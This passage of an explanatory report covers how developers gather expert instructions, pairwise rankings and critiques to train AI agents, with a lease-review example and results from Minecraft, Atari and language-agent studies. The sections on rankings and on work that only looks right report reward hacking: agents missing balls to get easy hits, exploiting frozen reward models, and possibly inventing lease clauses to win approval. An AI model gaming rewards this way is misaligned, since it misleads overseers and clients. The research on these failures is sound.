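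### Gaps that professional norms can fill

The company can still leave a lot out of its instructions because the lawyers have the same training. They know, for example, that a wrong date for ending the lease is much worse than a clumsy sentence, and that a reviewer must not invent a clause.

Professional norms can't provide facts about the product, such as who the reader is or whether the agent can ask the client a question before it answers. They also can't determine commercial choices, such as whether to produce a quick first check or a full review that takes longer to read.

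Some norms may also favor the wrong behavior, as Minecraft players' habits did with village animals. A lawyer is much more likely to face a claim for missing a risk than for mentioning too many, and so might naturally prefer reviews full of warnings and qualifications. That caution may serve a law firm well, but an agent that learned it could overwhelm a first-time tenant with minor risks. This gap is the hardest for a developer to spot, because the experts will probably agree with each other and the data will look consistent.

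The company could deal with most of this and keep the instruction short:

"You will see two reviews of the same lease. Prefer the one you would send to a small business owner who is renting a first office and has no lawyer. Never prefer a review that misstates a clause over one that does not. If both misstate a clause, skip the pair. Spend no more than 15 minutes on each pair."

This version has a goal, a reader, a prohibition, a rule for one hard case and a time limit. The lawyers still decide how blunt the review should be and which risks deserve the most space, and those are the judgements the company is paying for.

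### Changing the task instead of the text

Before BASALT, OpenAI had hired Minecraft players for a project called *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). At first it asked them only to play "like you normally would". It needed the recordings to train a model to infer from video which keys a player had pressed, so any ordinary play would do. A more detailed instruction would have made the recordings less varied without making them more useful.

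OpenAI later had to explain more when it wanted recordings of people building houses. It asked for a simple house made mainly of wood, dirt and sand, and told players to avoid difficult materials such as stone. According to the notes OpenAI published with the recordings, it then added that players should avoid all types of stone, that the house did not need to be suitable for sleeping in, and that stone tools were acceptable. Many players spent about the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and mining stone for better tools, as experienced players do.

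In the next version of the task, OpenAI gave the players tools and building materials at the start. It asked them to spend most of their time placing blocks, because placing seemed harder for the model to learn. The new starting conditions removed most of the reason to gather materials, so OpenAI didn't need to list forbidden materials. Similarly, if the lease company's lawyers spend most of their time checking quotations against the lease, the company could check the quotations with software first and show the lawyers only the reviews that pass.

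A developer that wants variety can simplify the starting conditions and give almost no instructions. For *CraftAssist* (2019), researchers gave crowdworkers 30 minutes and unlimited materials to build a house, with no further guidance. This is a reasonable way to collect many different houses, but it would be poor for teaching an agent to match a particular village.

### Examples, questions and chat

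Examples can settle points that are awkward to put into words, such as how large a waterfall needs to be. But contractors who see only one example may copy details that don't matter. The lease company could show its lawyers two good reviews, one long and one short, and explain why it would accept either, so that the lawyers know they can decide the length themselves.

Questions are useful because contractors find gaps that the developer did not think of. In one message about chopping trees, OpenAI called the idea of an iron axe reasonable and promised to look into it, so its players had evidently asked for better equipment as well as explanations. It also admitted that chopping trees gets boring quickly and asked players to do "at least a little bit".

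Answers given in conversation reach some contractors but not others. OpenAI warns in its notes that a clarification for one contractor could change how another behaved, and that it was not feasible to publish what each contractor had seen. Two players with the same written prompt may therefore have been following different instructions. OpenAI limited the problem by giving its recorder a new version number when the prompt changed and publishing the main clarifications for each version.

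*Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) used the same contractor recordings as training data four years later. Researchers outside the project who reuse these recordings can read the prompts and the main clarifications, but they can't recover every conversation that shaped what the players did.

A developer can avoid much of this by sending each answer to everyone and adding it, with a date, to the written instruction. It can also ask experts to mark cases the instruction did not settle. *Let Guidelines Guide You* describes a stricter version from a project on antisemitism, in which annotators had to state which guideline applied to each item. For a one-line instruction, a tick box labelled "the instruction didn't help me here" would be enough. If the lawyers kept ticking it for pairs in which one review was long and the other short, the company would know to add a sentence about length.

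## Rankings: learning from which behaviour the expert prefers

To train its reward model on comparisons, the lease company has to turn the lawyers' choices between pairs of reviews into a score that applies to any review.

### How choices become scores

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score and that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher one. For an agent, the options are segments, which are stretches of a trajectory. The reward model gives each step in a segment a reward, and R(A) and R(B) are the totals for segments A and B. The probability that a person prefers A is then:

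P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the totals. If they are equal, it predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A's total is higher by 1.1, it predicts 75 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

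People also misread things or press the wrong key, even when the right answer is obvious, so some developers assume that one answer in ten is random. Half of those random answers will favour A, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, and 75 per cent falls to 72.5. The prediction can never rise above 95 per cent, which limits how much a single slip on an easy pair can distort the rewards.

The developer trains the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is:

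loss = −μ(A) × ln P(A over B) − μ(B) × ln P(B over A)

The two μ values are 1 and 0 if the person chose A, 0 and 1 if the person chose B, and 0.5 each for a tie. If the model predicted a 75 per cent chance of A, the loss is 0.29 when the person chooses A and 1.39 when the person chooses B, and training changes the rewards more in the second case. The same formula works for rankings, because a lawyer who puts four reviews in order has in effect answered six pairwise comparisons.

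As the agent trains, software picks pairs of segments from its latest attempts for people to judge, and the developer refits the reward model to their answers.

A choice between two options doesn't show how much better the preferred one is. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that a pair with rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same label as a pair with rewards of 10 and 100. Similarly, a lawyer who prefers a flawless review to one with the wrong termination date, and also to one with a clumsy sentence, gives the same answer both times. The reward model can learn that the wrong date is worse only if some pairs compare a review that has one fault with a review that has the other.

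### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* introduced the modern version of this method. Earlier researchers had used comparisons to train agents on much simpler tasks. Christiano's team, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, used comparisons to train agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. These tasks already have scoring rules, which the team hid from the agents and used only to check the results.

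The feedback came from contractors who had no experience with the robotics tasks or the algorithm, except on two of those tasks, where one of the authors stood in because time was short. The authors also gave the feedback for the backflip. The experiments therefore show how well ordinary people can judge behaviour that is easy to see, but they are not evidence about professional judgement.

Each task came with a description of one or two sentences. For BeamRider, a spaceship game, it was "shoot enemy ships (good), and don't get shot (very bad)". The contractors watched two clips side by side, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one "in which better things happen". They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the pairs marked "can't tell".

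The contractors had less discretion than such a short description suggests. They were given a page of common rules, which required them to judge only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there. If the agent was already dead when a clip started, they were to treat it as average play. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. Some of the robotics descriptions also set priorities. With the one-legged Hopper robot, for example, contractors were to judge movement to the right first and use height only to break ties.

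People took three to five seconds on average to give each answer, so a whole task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers took this time into account when they chose the length of the clips. Even a very short clip took people a moment to understand, and for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Single frames worked much worse than clips for the same number of comparisons.

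To see how much human error mattered, the team also trained agents on synthetic labels, made by a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true score. On the robotics tasks, people made 700 comparisons per task. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, and agents trained on 700 labels came close to those trained on the true score. On the Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game. Agents trained on these usually performed similarly to or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often matched agents trained on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. Each result from human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

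Human feedback worked better than the program's on Ant, a four-legged robot. One sentence in the contractors' instructions put standing upright ahead of speed, and this apparently helped the robot learn to walk. The scoring rule that engineers had written for the task also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

In the racing game Enduro, the contractors were told to favour passing other cars, which an untrained agent almost never manages by chance. They went beyond this and tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and their agent outscored one trained by a similar method using the game's real score. In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers suggest that this is because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge.

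The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The early clips came from agents that could barely play, so the reward model had no information about which behaviour was better once the agents could return the ball.

The researchers estimated that training an agent to play an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, assuming five hours at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing. Expert judgement of long documents costs far more. If the lease company's lawyers earned $100 an hour and spent 15 minutes on each pair, 700 comparisons would cost $17,500.

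### Starting from demonstrations

When an agent plays badly, people have little basis for preferring one clip to another, because both show it failing. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this by combining comparisons with demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine attempts at each of nine Atari games, and the agent learned to imitate them before the comparisons began. A program supplied the comparisons in most of the experiments, and contractors with no background in reinforcement learning supplied them in the rest.

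With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Training on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The agents also outplayed the tester at Pong and Enduro, which they could not have done by imitation. The Pong result is less impressive because the tester lost to the computer by eight points on average.

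The contractors did clearly worse than the program in three games and better in only one. Between 5 and 10 per cent of their answers were mistakes, which did little harm in most games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. They applied a sensible standard that wasn't the one the developer wanted, as a lawyer might by preferring every review with an extra warning.

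The lease company could probably start most cheaply by having the lawyers write a few dozen reviews themselves. The lawyers would then be comparing two competent reviews, a task where their judgement is worth paying for.

### Why long trajectories are hard to compare

An Atari clip contains 25 steps, but an agent working on a lease might run dozens of searches before it writes anything. A lawyer comparing two full trajectories has to remember the first while reading the second. The lawyer's single choice won't show which steps mattered, because one agent may have searched more carefully while the other wrote a clearer summary.

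Trajectories also differ in length. The Bradley-Terry formula adds up rewards over steps, so a longer trajectory can get a higher total just by having more steps. Christiano's team avoided this by cutting all the clips for a task to the same length, but developers can't do that with complete tasks. For *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026), people recorded phone tasks twice, once as a user who puts privacy first and once as one who puts usefulness first. The two recordings often had different numbers of steps, which made them hard to compare as sequences.

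DeepMind found it hard to compare sessions in a simulated house where an agent follows a player's instructions, such as putting an orange duck on a shelf. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) likens comparing two of these open-ended sessions to comparing apples and oranges. Even if both start from the same point, the conversation soon takes them in different directions.

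Raters instead judged moments within a single session. They scrolled through a video and gave a good mark where the agent made progress towards its goal, such as by picking up the duck, and a bad mark where it moved away from the goal, such as by wandering into the wrong room. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per five-minute session.

The researchers treated each mark as a comparison between two moments. If all the marks between two moments are good, the reward model should score the later moment higher, and if all are bad, the earlier one. The researchers ignored pairs with both kinds of mark in between. They trained the reward model with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula and rewarded the agent at each step for any rise in the score.

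The agent, which had first learned by imitation, succeeded in 89 per cent of live sessions. This was about 93 per cent of the rate that people achieved in the same role, and significantly better than imitation alone. On a separate tower-building task, two rounds of new sessions and marks produced an agent that did better than people. The raters could easily recognise progress because the tasks were household ones that need no professional knowledge.

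The method's main weakness for skilled work is that raters may focus on what is good or bad in the moment. Abramson and colleagues warn of this, and say it would produce short-sighted agents that avoid a necessary step because it looks like a setback. A lawyer marking the lease agent's searches might give a bad mark for opening an old version of the lease, even if the agent needed it to find out what had changed. Such marks suit tasks where an expert can tell whether a step is progress without knowing how the attempt ends.

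### What a choice leaves unsaid

A choice alone doesn't explain why the expert preferred one behaviour or show whether that behaviour was any good. For BASALT, Milani and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of videos in which two players attempted the same task from the same starting point. The workers chose the better player or called a draw. They also answered several narrower questions and wrote at least 100 characters to justify their choice.

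The researchers screened the 65 crowdworkers, who were not professionals, by requiring at least 10,000 completed jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an acceptance rate of 99 per cent, and a score of 65 per cent on a Minecraft quiz. The workers made 3,049 comparisons, which took about five minutes each on average. The researchers had expected each one to take 15 minutes, so the fee of $3.75 per comparison worked out at almost $44 an hour. The whole exercise cost $14,849, or just under $5 a comparison.

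The written reasons record a lot that the choices alone would have left out. One worker preferred a player who had failed the waterfall task, because that player could at least find a way around the mountain and the opponent could not. Another chose a player who had built a house, but noted that the house used the wrong kind of block. A reward model trained only on these choices would learn to score both winners above their opponents, but its training data would not show that one had failed the task and the other had made a mistake.

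Answers to the narrower questions also showed that the contest's leading agent came closer than its rivals to the human players' rate of making waterfalls, but that it chose poor locations and took poor pictures. The researchers used all these answers to rank the agents, not to train them, so the data can't show how much training on the reasons would improve an agent.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, trained a simulated walking robot using people's comparisons of clips on five separate attributes, including speed, stride length and torso height. The trained robot changed how it walked when the researchers asked it to go faster or stand more upright. The lease company could likewise ask its lawyers which review is more thorough and which is easier to read, then decide how much each quality should count.

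It can also be unclear what the person was judging when they chose. Suppose one agent searches an appendix for a break clause and finds nothing, while another doesn't look. The outcome is the same, but the first agent made the better decision. The Bradley-Terry formula in its usual form assumes people add up the good and bad things that happen in a segment. The rival regret model assumes they judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available.

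*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether the wording of the question could push people towards one of these accounts. A question written to favour adding up outcomes shifted their choices slightly in that direction, but one written to favour regret made no statistically significant difference. Rewording the question is easy and worth trying, but one sentence probably won't change how people judge.

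### Work that only looks right

People can reward only what they notice, so training on their approval can favour work that only looks good. Ibarz and colleagues saw a simple case of this in Pong and Breakout. Their contractors gave priority to hitting the ball, which looks like good play in a clip of under two seconds. The agents learned to miss the ball sometimes, because the restart offered an easy hit.

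A reward model can also have faults that no person introduced. In another experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them. In three of the games, the agents found loopholes that kept raising their predicted reward while their actual score collapsed. Failures this persistent appeared only when the feedback had stopped.

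Fresh feedback works only if the expert can see the fault. A lawyer with 15 minutes can't check every quotation in two lease reviews. If a confident review with an invented clause wins as often as an accurate one, the rankings don't reward the agent for the slower work of finding the real clause. The agent may even learn to avoid that work, because an invented clause can be closer to what the client hopes to hear.

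Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, found related weaknesses in AI judges. They collected 1,171 pairs of trajectories from language-model agents that used tools, and tested whether various models could pick the better trajectory in each pair. The best judge was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy dropped sharply on the longest inputs, where several judges did worse than chance.

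Many of the judges' errors came from rewarding the appearance of work. They often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly. They gave agents credit for retrying after a tool error, even if the agent repeated exactly the same command. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges favoured agents that had completed the original request.

These results are limited because the judges included models such as GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, and because the "right" answers came from other AI models. Two people checked 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, with chance-corrected scores of 0.71 to 0.86, but those scores don't measure how often they agreed with the AI labels. A tired lawyer would plausibly also mistake activity for diligence, though Wang and colleagues didn't test professionals.

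Showing the expert more of the trajectory is a partial remedy. An expert who sees the agent's search results can catch a fluent answer that contradicts them. The "can't tell" option also helps, because it stops people from guessing. But the developer then learns nothing from the pairs that are hardest to judge, which may be the ones where the agent's bad behaviour is most likely to go unnoticed. Christiano's team asked its Atari contractors to use the option as little as possible.

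### Comparing language-model agents

Recent studies of language-model agents make comparison easier by narrowing the question. In *RideWay* (2026), people read two transcripts of an agent successfully completing the same task and judged only which one took fewer unnecessary detours. The researchers encouraged them to call a tie when the two were about equal. They also hid the number of tool calls, which would have misled people because some repeated steps are justified. For example, an agent has good reason to reapply a customer's preferred driver after changing an order, but not to keep sending a faulty command.

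*RideWay* also had people sort eight successful attempts at a task into four levels of efficiency. Someone who put two attempts in each level would produce 24 ordered pairs and four ties from reading eight transcripts. Comparing the attempts one pair at a time would mean rereading many of the transcripts.

*PADMÉ* (2026) tells people to compare conversations on one named criterion and ignore everything else. It warns them that a conversation can fail the task and still be the better one on that criterion. People also record whether each answer is a guess, a leaning or a certainty, which keeps some of the information that a choice alone would lose.

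Another approach is to ask about a single decision. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), people judged whether an agent should answer from the information it already had or call a tool for an update in each of 5,592 situations. The researchers dropped the 46 per cent without a clear preference. So even a question about one step often has no clear answer, and a developer that forced a choice every time would train its agent partly on noise.

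Narrow questions move part of the judgement from the expert to the developer. If the lease company asks only which review is more efficient, it has already decided that efficiency matters, and it has to combine the answers to its different questions itself. This is reasonable when the company knows what it wants, but less useful when it hired lawyers because it didn't know what makes a good review.

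In robotics research, people still compare trajectories to train agents. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people outside the research team each compared 50 pairs of videos for each of two simulated robot tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. They had a task description and could not call a tie. Researchers training language models now often have other models do most of the labelling. *TaP* (2025) had at least five language models judge each pair of answers, and swapped their order to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

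Among the studies of language-model agents here, *RideWay* and *PADMÉ* used human comparisons to test automatic measures and judges. Neither shows how much the largest developers still pay experts to compare trajectories for training. They do suggest that with a small budget, it is sensible to let software or an AI judge handle most pairs. The lawyers would then compare the pairs that depend on professional judgement, along with a sample of the rest to check that the AI judge isn't rewarding reviews that only look careful.

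## Critiques and corrections: learning from what the expert says is wrong

The company can ask its lawyers to write down what is wrong with each lease review, as well as choose between reviews. Suppose the agent tells a client that she can end her lease after three years by giving two months' notice. The lawyer writes: "The tenant must give six months' notice, not two. The agent quoted clause 14 without opening the amendment that replaced it."

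The company still has to turn this comment into training data. It can have someone revise the review and train the agent to imitate the revision, or train the agent to write the critique. It can also make preference pairs from the passages lawyers mark, or sort many comments into measures of the agent's behavior.

### Revising the review

The most direct approach is to correct the review and fine-tune the agent on the corrected version. The lawyer can make the change, or someone else can work from the lawyer's comment. The chip company NVIDIA split the work this way in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It recruited more than 7,000 annotators through two vendors, and required relevant qualifications, such as a degree or software engineering experience, for science and programming questions. Some annotators wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful a chatbot's answer was, and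 others edited the answers to match those comments. NVIDIA then trained one model to write such comments and another to make the edits.

Early in the project, editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought was wrong. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Edits that followed the comments lengthened the same answers by about 33 characters. A hurried editor at the lease company might delete the sentence about notice instead of looking up the amendment.

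An AI model can also revise its own work. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer a question, read a critique and answer again. The paper then trains the model to give the second answer at the first attempt, because it won't have a critique to read when it is in use.

Training an agent only on the finished review doesn't show it where its work went wrong. The lease agent would learn to write "six months" in this case, but its mistake was failing to open the amendment. The next lease will have a different notice period. To change how the agent works, the company has to correct the trajectory at the point where it went wrong.

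### Correcting the first mistake

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built by the AI company StepFun for correcting a model's answers. The annotator reads until the first wrong token (a word or part of a word), then clicks one of the model's own likely alternatives or types a replacement. The tool deletes everything after that point, the model continues from the corrected text, and the annotator repeats the process until the answer is good enough.

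The tool can also hold an agent's tool calls until the annotator approves them. If the lease agent tried to submit its review without opening the amendment, the lawyer could reject the call and write "check the amendment first". The agent would then open the amendment and continue the review. The company could train the agent to imitate the corrected trajectory and keep the rejected one as a bad example.

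In a small test, three full-time annotators worked on 21 image-description prompts. They took a median of 330 seconds per prompt with onPanda, 681 when they edited the model's answer by hand, and 336 when they ranked four answers. The averages were closer, at 516 seconds for onPanda, 711 for editing and 684 for ranking. Ranking produced an answer good enough for a model to imitate for only 11 of the 21 prompts, while the other two methods let annotators keep working until they had one. onPanda was faster than editing partly because models often repeat a mistake, and fixing the first instance can prevent the rest.

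StepFun's 24 annotators completed 1,257 agent sessions, which took a median of 31 minutes each, compared with under two minutes for image and audio work. An average session had about five tool calls and between eight and nine corrections. Annotators typed more than a third of these corrections themselves, compared with a quarter in image work, so the model's suggestions were less useful in agent work.

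These figures show that people can produce corrected agent trajectories at a practical speed, but not that the trajectories improve an agent. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the corrections, and they ran no controlled test of agent work.

Annotators don't always agree on where the first mistake is. When four people corrected the same answers to 21 prompts, any two of them started at the same token 31 per cent of the time, and within four tokens of each other 44 per cent of the time. One property lawyer might intervene when the agent misquotes the notice period, while another might intervene several steps earlier, when it skips the attachments.

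### Training on the critique itself

Zeng and colleagues went further and trained agents to write the critiques. Their method, critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT), has four steps:

1. The agent attempts each training task 16 times.
2. An expert labels every step right or wrong. For each wrong step, the expert writes a critique and the action the agent should have taken.
3. For a wrong step, the training example keeps the mistake in view and adds a message that a coach has flagged it. The agent has to respond with the critique and then the corrected action. For a right step, it simply has to repeat what it did.
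4. The developer fine-tunes the agent on these examples.

The fine-tuning minimises the usual loss for imitation, with a weight on each example:

loss = −Σ weight × ln P(target response | context)

The weight is 1 for wrong steps and 0.1 for right ones. In the lease case, the context would be everything the agent had done up to and including quoting clause 14, followed by the coach's message. The target response would be "I quoted clause 14 without checking whether the amendment replaced it", then the command that opens the amendment. After training, the agent works without the coach and doesn't stop to criticise itself.

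Zeng and colleagues tested CAFT on four models from the Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 families, using the same customer service and simulated online store environments as in their tests of demonstrations. They compared CAFT with training on corrected actions alone, which replaces the mistake with the right action and gives no explanation. They also tried leaving the mistake in the example but training on only the correction or only the critique. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

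| Environment and model | Before training | Correction, mistake removed | Correction, mistake kept | Critique only | CAFT (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
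| Store, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Store, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Store, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Store, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

CAFT beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight cases, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Much of this gain comes from Nemotron in the store. Without that case, the average is 5.6 points.

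Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone in all eight cases, by an average of 5.0 points. This is surprising, because the critique-only agents never practised the right action after a mistake. One plausible explanation is that a critique gives a reason that applies elsewhere. The correction "six months" is right for one lease, but "check whether an amendment replaced the clause" is good advice for nearly all of them. Critiques also often imply the correction. The expert's instructions for the store included the example critique "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", which implies that the agent should have selected the color first.

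### Would it work with human experts?

The expert in all of these experiments was an AI model, Gemma 4 31B, which had access to reference answers, including the right actions and the criteria for success. Zeng and colleagues mention feedback from people only as a possibility for future work.

The expert's explanations were much less useful without the reference answers. Removing the answers lowered the success rates of the three smaller models in customer service by an average of 7.5 points, more than giving the expert less detailed instructions did. In two of the three cases, CAFT with an expert who lacked the answers did worse than plain corrections from an expert who had them.

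A lawyer with 15 minutes and a 60-page lease is probably closer to the uninformed expert. The company could help by supplying a verified list of the lease's main terms. *Shepherd* (2023), an early project to train a model that criticises other models' answers, similarly gave human annotators a correct answer to help them find errors in the one they were judging.

Another result is more encouraging for human experts: Gemma 4 31B's success rate rose by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 in the store when it criticised its own attempts. The critic had the same abilities as the agent but more information. A property lawyer also has information that the agent lacks, although it is general knowledge of leases rather than the answer to each task.

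The amount of feedback is harder to reproduce. The store tasks alone required the expert to check 1,600 attempts step by step. StepFun's annotators typically spent 31 minutes on an agent session, and at that rate the checking would take more than 800 hours. A few lawyers could realistically comment on only a fraction of that many attempts, and CAFT's results don't show whether that would be enough.

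Lawyers could still copy some of what the AI expert did. Its customer-service instructions were to approve a step unless it contained a mistake that would affect the outcome. For the store, it had to justify each critique using only what the agent could see. A lawyer who knows that a landlord is difficult should therefore cite a clause in the lease instead, because the agent can't learn from a reason it has no way to discover. Lawyers should also mark the steps that were right. Leaving those out of the training data lowered Nemotron's customer-service score by 7.1 points.

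### Turning marked passages into preference pairs

Lawyers could also highlight the bad parts of a review and tick a reason for each, instead of writing a full critique. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested this with four annotators, whom they don't describe as experts. The annotators read pairs of long answers from a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong", and chose the better answer.

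The model then rewrote each answer in steps, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Suppose the lawyer marks the lease review's opening as too wordy and its notice period as wrong. The first rewrite shortens the opening, and the second also corrects the notice period. The company trains the agent to prefer the first rewrite to the original, and the second to the first. Each pair differs mainly in one fault, which makes what the agent should learn much clearer. But ticking "factually wrong" doesn't supply the right period, so the lawyer would have to write it in or the model would have to be given the amendment.

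The extra feedback took little time. Annotators spent an average of 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they highlighted text, gave reasons and chose one, only 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds they spent when they just chose. This is probably because they had to read both answers carefully in either case. The extra feedback would also add little to lawyers' time if they spent most of it reading the lease and the reviews.

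The model trained on stepwise rewrites also did better when people compared answers from the trained models. Its Elo rating was 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on ordinary choices, which implies that people would prefer its answer to the other model's about 73 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough because it comes from 263 comparisons covering all the models in the study, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rating gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

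The stepwise method produced 1,303 training pairs and the ordinary choices 277, but the extra pairs don't explain most of the gain. When the researchers cut the stepwise pairs to 277, the model still scored 1620. A model trained on pairs of each original and its final rewrite scored 1612, so a developer could probably skip the intermediate versions.

Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a chance-corrected score of 0.47, but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that people noticed different things, since nobody had to mark every fault. This explanation is reasonable, but it means an unmarked passage is not evidence of good work.

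Experts could mark the steps of a trajectory in the same way. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) used a computer program as the annotator. It chose between two clips of a simulated robot and marked the moments that decided the choice. Training then pushed the reward model to base its prediction on those moments. The robots learned faster, but the experiment can't show how well people would pick out the decisive moments.

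### Turning comments into measures of behaviour

A single comment about an amendment may concern an isolated mistake, but similar comments from lawyers on 20 trajectories show that the agent has a habit. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models to find such patterns in open-ended comments.

A model first splits each comment into separate points and links each point to the behaviour it describes. Another model groups similar behaviours into measures and defines each measure, with good and bad examples. An AI judge then scores new trajectories on each measure as good, bad or not applicable. The comment about clause 14 might join others about missed schedules and side letters under a measure called "checks for later changes". The company could then track how often the agent does this, or fine-tune it on the trajectories that score best.

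Commenting on a trajectory took less than five minutes. Ordinary users provided the comments for one set of tasks, and five of the paper's authors provided the rest. These authors are experts in AI agents, but not in professions such as law.

The researchers checked whether the measures reflected what people had commented on. The AI judge's scores matched 60 to 88 per cent of the points in the comments, depending on the environment. An earlier study had attributed a quarter of failures on a web-browsing test to agents misreading images, but AutoLibra's commentators saw only text and did not raise this problem, so its measures missed it.

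The measures also helped to improve agents. On the puzzle game Baba Is AI, two of the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its scores on the measures, and its success rate rose from 33.3 to 52.7 per cent over three rounds. Some of that gain may reflect their skill at writing instructions. Each round needed comments on only 18 trajectories, which a lawyer could write in an hour or two. On the web-browsing test, the researchers fine-tuned an agent on the 10 per cent of attempts that scored best, and its success rate rose from 34.8 to 39.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on attempts that an AI judge rated successful brought no significant improvement.

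### AI help for human critics

Critics miss faults, especially in long documents. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of AI help in which OpenAI's labellers looked for faults in summaries. Some labellers worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50 per cent more faults and took only slightly longer.

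The labellers could have been accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers included summaries that other labellers had deliberately made misleading. Labellers with help found the planted fault 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those without. The labellers who wrote these summaries judged 71 per cent of the assisted critiques valid and 73 per cent of the unassisted ones. The help therefore produced more valid critiques at almost the same accuracy, although most of the additional faults were minor.

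OpenAI later tried this with programmers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each one. The researchers used this material to train a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors reviewing such code took a median of about 50 minutes, yet caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. The researchers attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries.

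Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases involving naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than humans did. Contractors who started from its critique and removed the bad points were more thorough than those working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did. CriticGPT was a GPT-4-class model, so current models would probably help more.

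This kind of help can also mislead people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's judgement with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the examples the AI got wrong. Showing them two AI outputs with contrasting judgements seemed to reduce the problem. The lease company could ask lawyers to write their own comments before showing them the AI's list.

### Vague and trivial comments

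A comment such as "this could be clearer" gives an editor or an AI model almost no information about what to change. *AutoLibra* told commentators to name specific good or bad behaviour and avoid remarks like "The agent is good at solving the task". *Shepherd* gave its annotators examples of good and bad critiques. The lease company could ask lawyers to point to a passage, say what is wrong and explain how it could harm the client. Categories can also help. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers sorted 8,035 edits to AI-written text into seven categories and chose "Other" only ten times.

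Specific comments can still be about the wrong things. Awkward wording is easier to spot than a missed amendment, so a lawyer might make ten comments about style and one about the notice period. If the company counts all the comments equally, it will train the agent mainly to write better sentences.

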